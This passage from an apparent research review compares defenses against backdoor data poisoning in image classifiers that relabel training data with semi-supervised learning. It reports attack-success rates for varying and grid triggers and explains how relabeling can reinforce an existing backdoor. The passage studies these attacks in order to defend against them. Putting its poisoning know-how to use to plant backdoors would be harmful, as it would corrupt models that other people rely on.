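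Trusting more images gives the model more correct labels but also more false ones. Huang and colleagues warn that trusting too large a share can recreate the backdoor. Gao and colleagues' method failed against some attacks when they enlarged the trusted set too quickly early in training.

They also found that Huang and colleagues' method failed against a trigger that varies by image, with 100% attack success, compared with 1.3% for their own method. The rate of poisoned images in the trusted set reached 9.2% with Huang and colleagues' method and 1.1% with their own. They suspect the failure began when Huang and colleagues' method trained the final layer on all the labels, including the false ones.

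### When the model already has the backdoor

Relabeling also fails if the model that assigns the new labels already responds to the trigger. In the worked example, the triggered ship drops out of the loss once the trigger's weight passes 0.56, so it can no longer correct the model. Above a weight of 6.44, FixMatch labels the ship "airplane", and training on that label strengthens the backdoor.

Ying and Wu argue that their semi-supervised stage cannot restore the backdoor, because strong distortions ruin the trigger and the poisoned images have no labels to link it to. The successful grid attacks show that neither reason holds in general. Ying and Wu's own results also show that their defense depends heavily on the unlearning stage. When they left it out, the final attack success hardly fell. When they included it, unlearning cut attack success for the small square trigger from 99.96% to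 0.08%, and clean accuracy fell from 75.54% to 61.16%. FixMatch then raised accuracy to 93.08%, while attack success rose only to 0.24%.

Huang and colleagues replaced the self-supervised features in their defense with features from ordinary training on the poisoned labels and left the rest of the defense unchanged. Final attack success was between 98.4% and 100% for all four attacks. With those features, a poisoned image probably has a low loss under its false label, so the filter keeps that label. If the filter does remove the label, semi-supervised training may assign the same one again.

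An attacker could also try to make a clean model assign the wrong labels. Gao and colleagues designed a trigger that makes poisoned images resemble the target class to a separate model. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time without a defense and 1.5% of the time with their defense. They attribute the drop to the trigger working poorly on models other than the one used to produce it. DeHiB had the same weakness when the attacker lacked the victim's labeled images.
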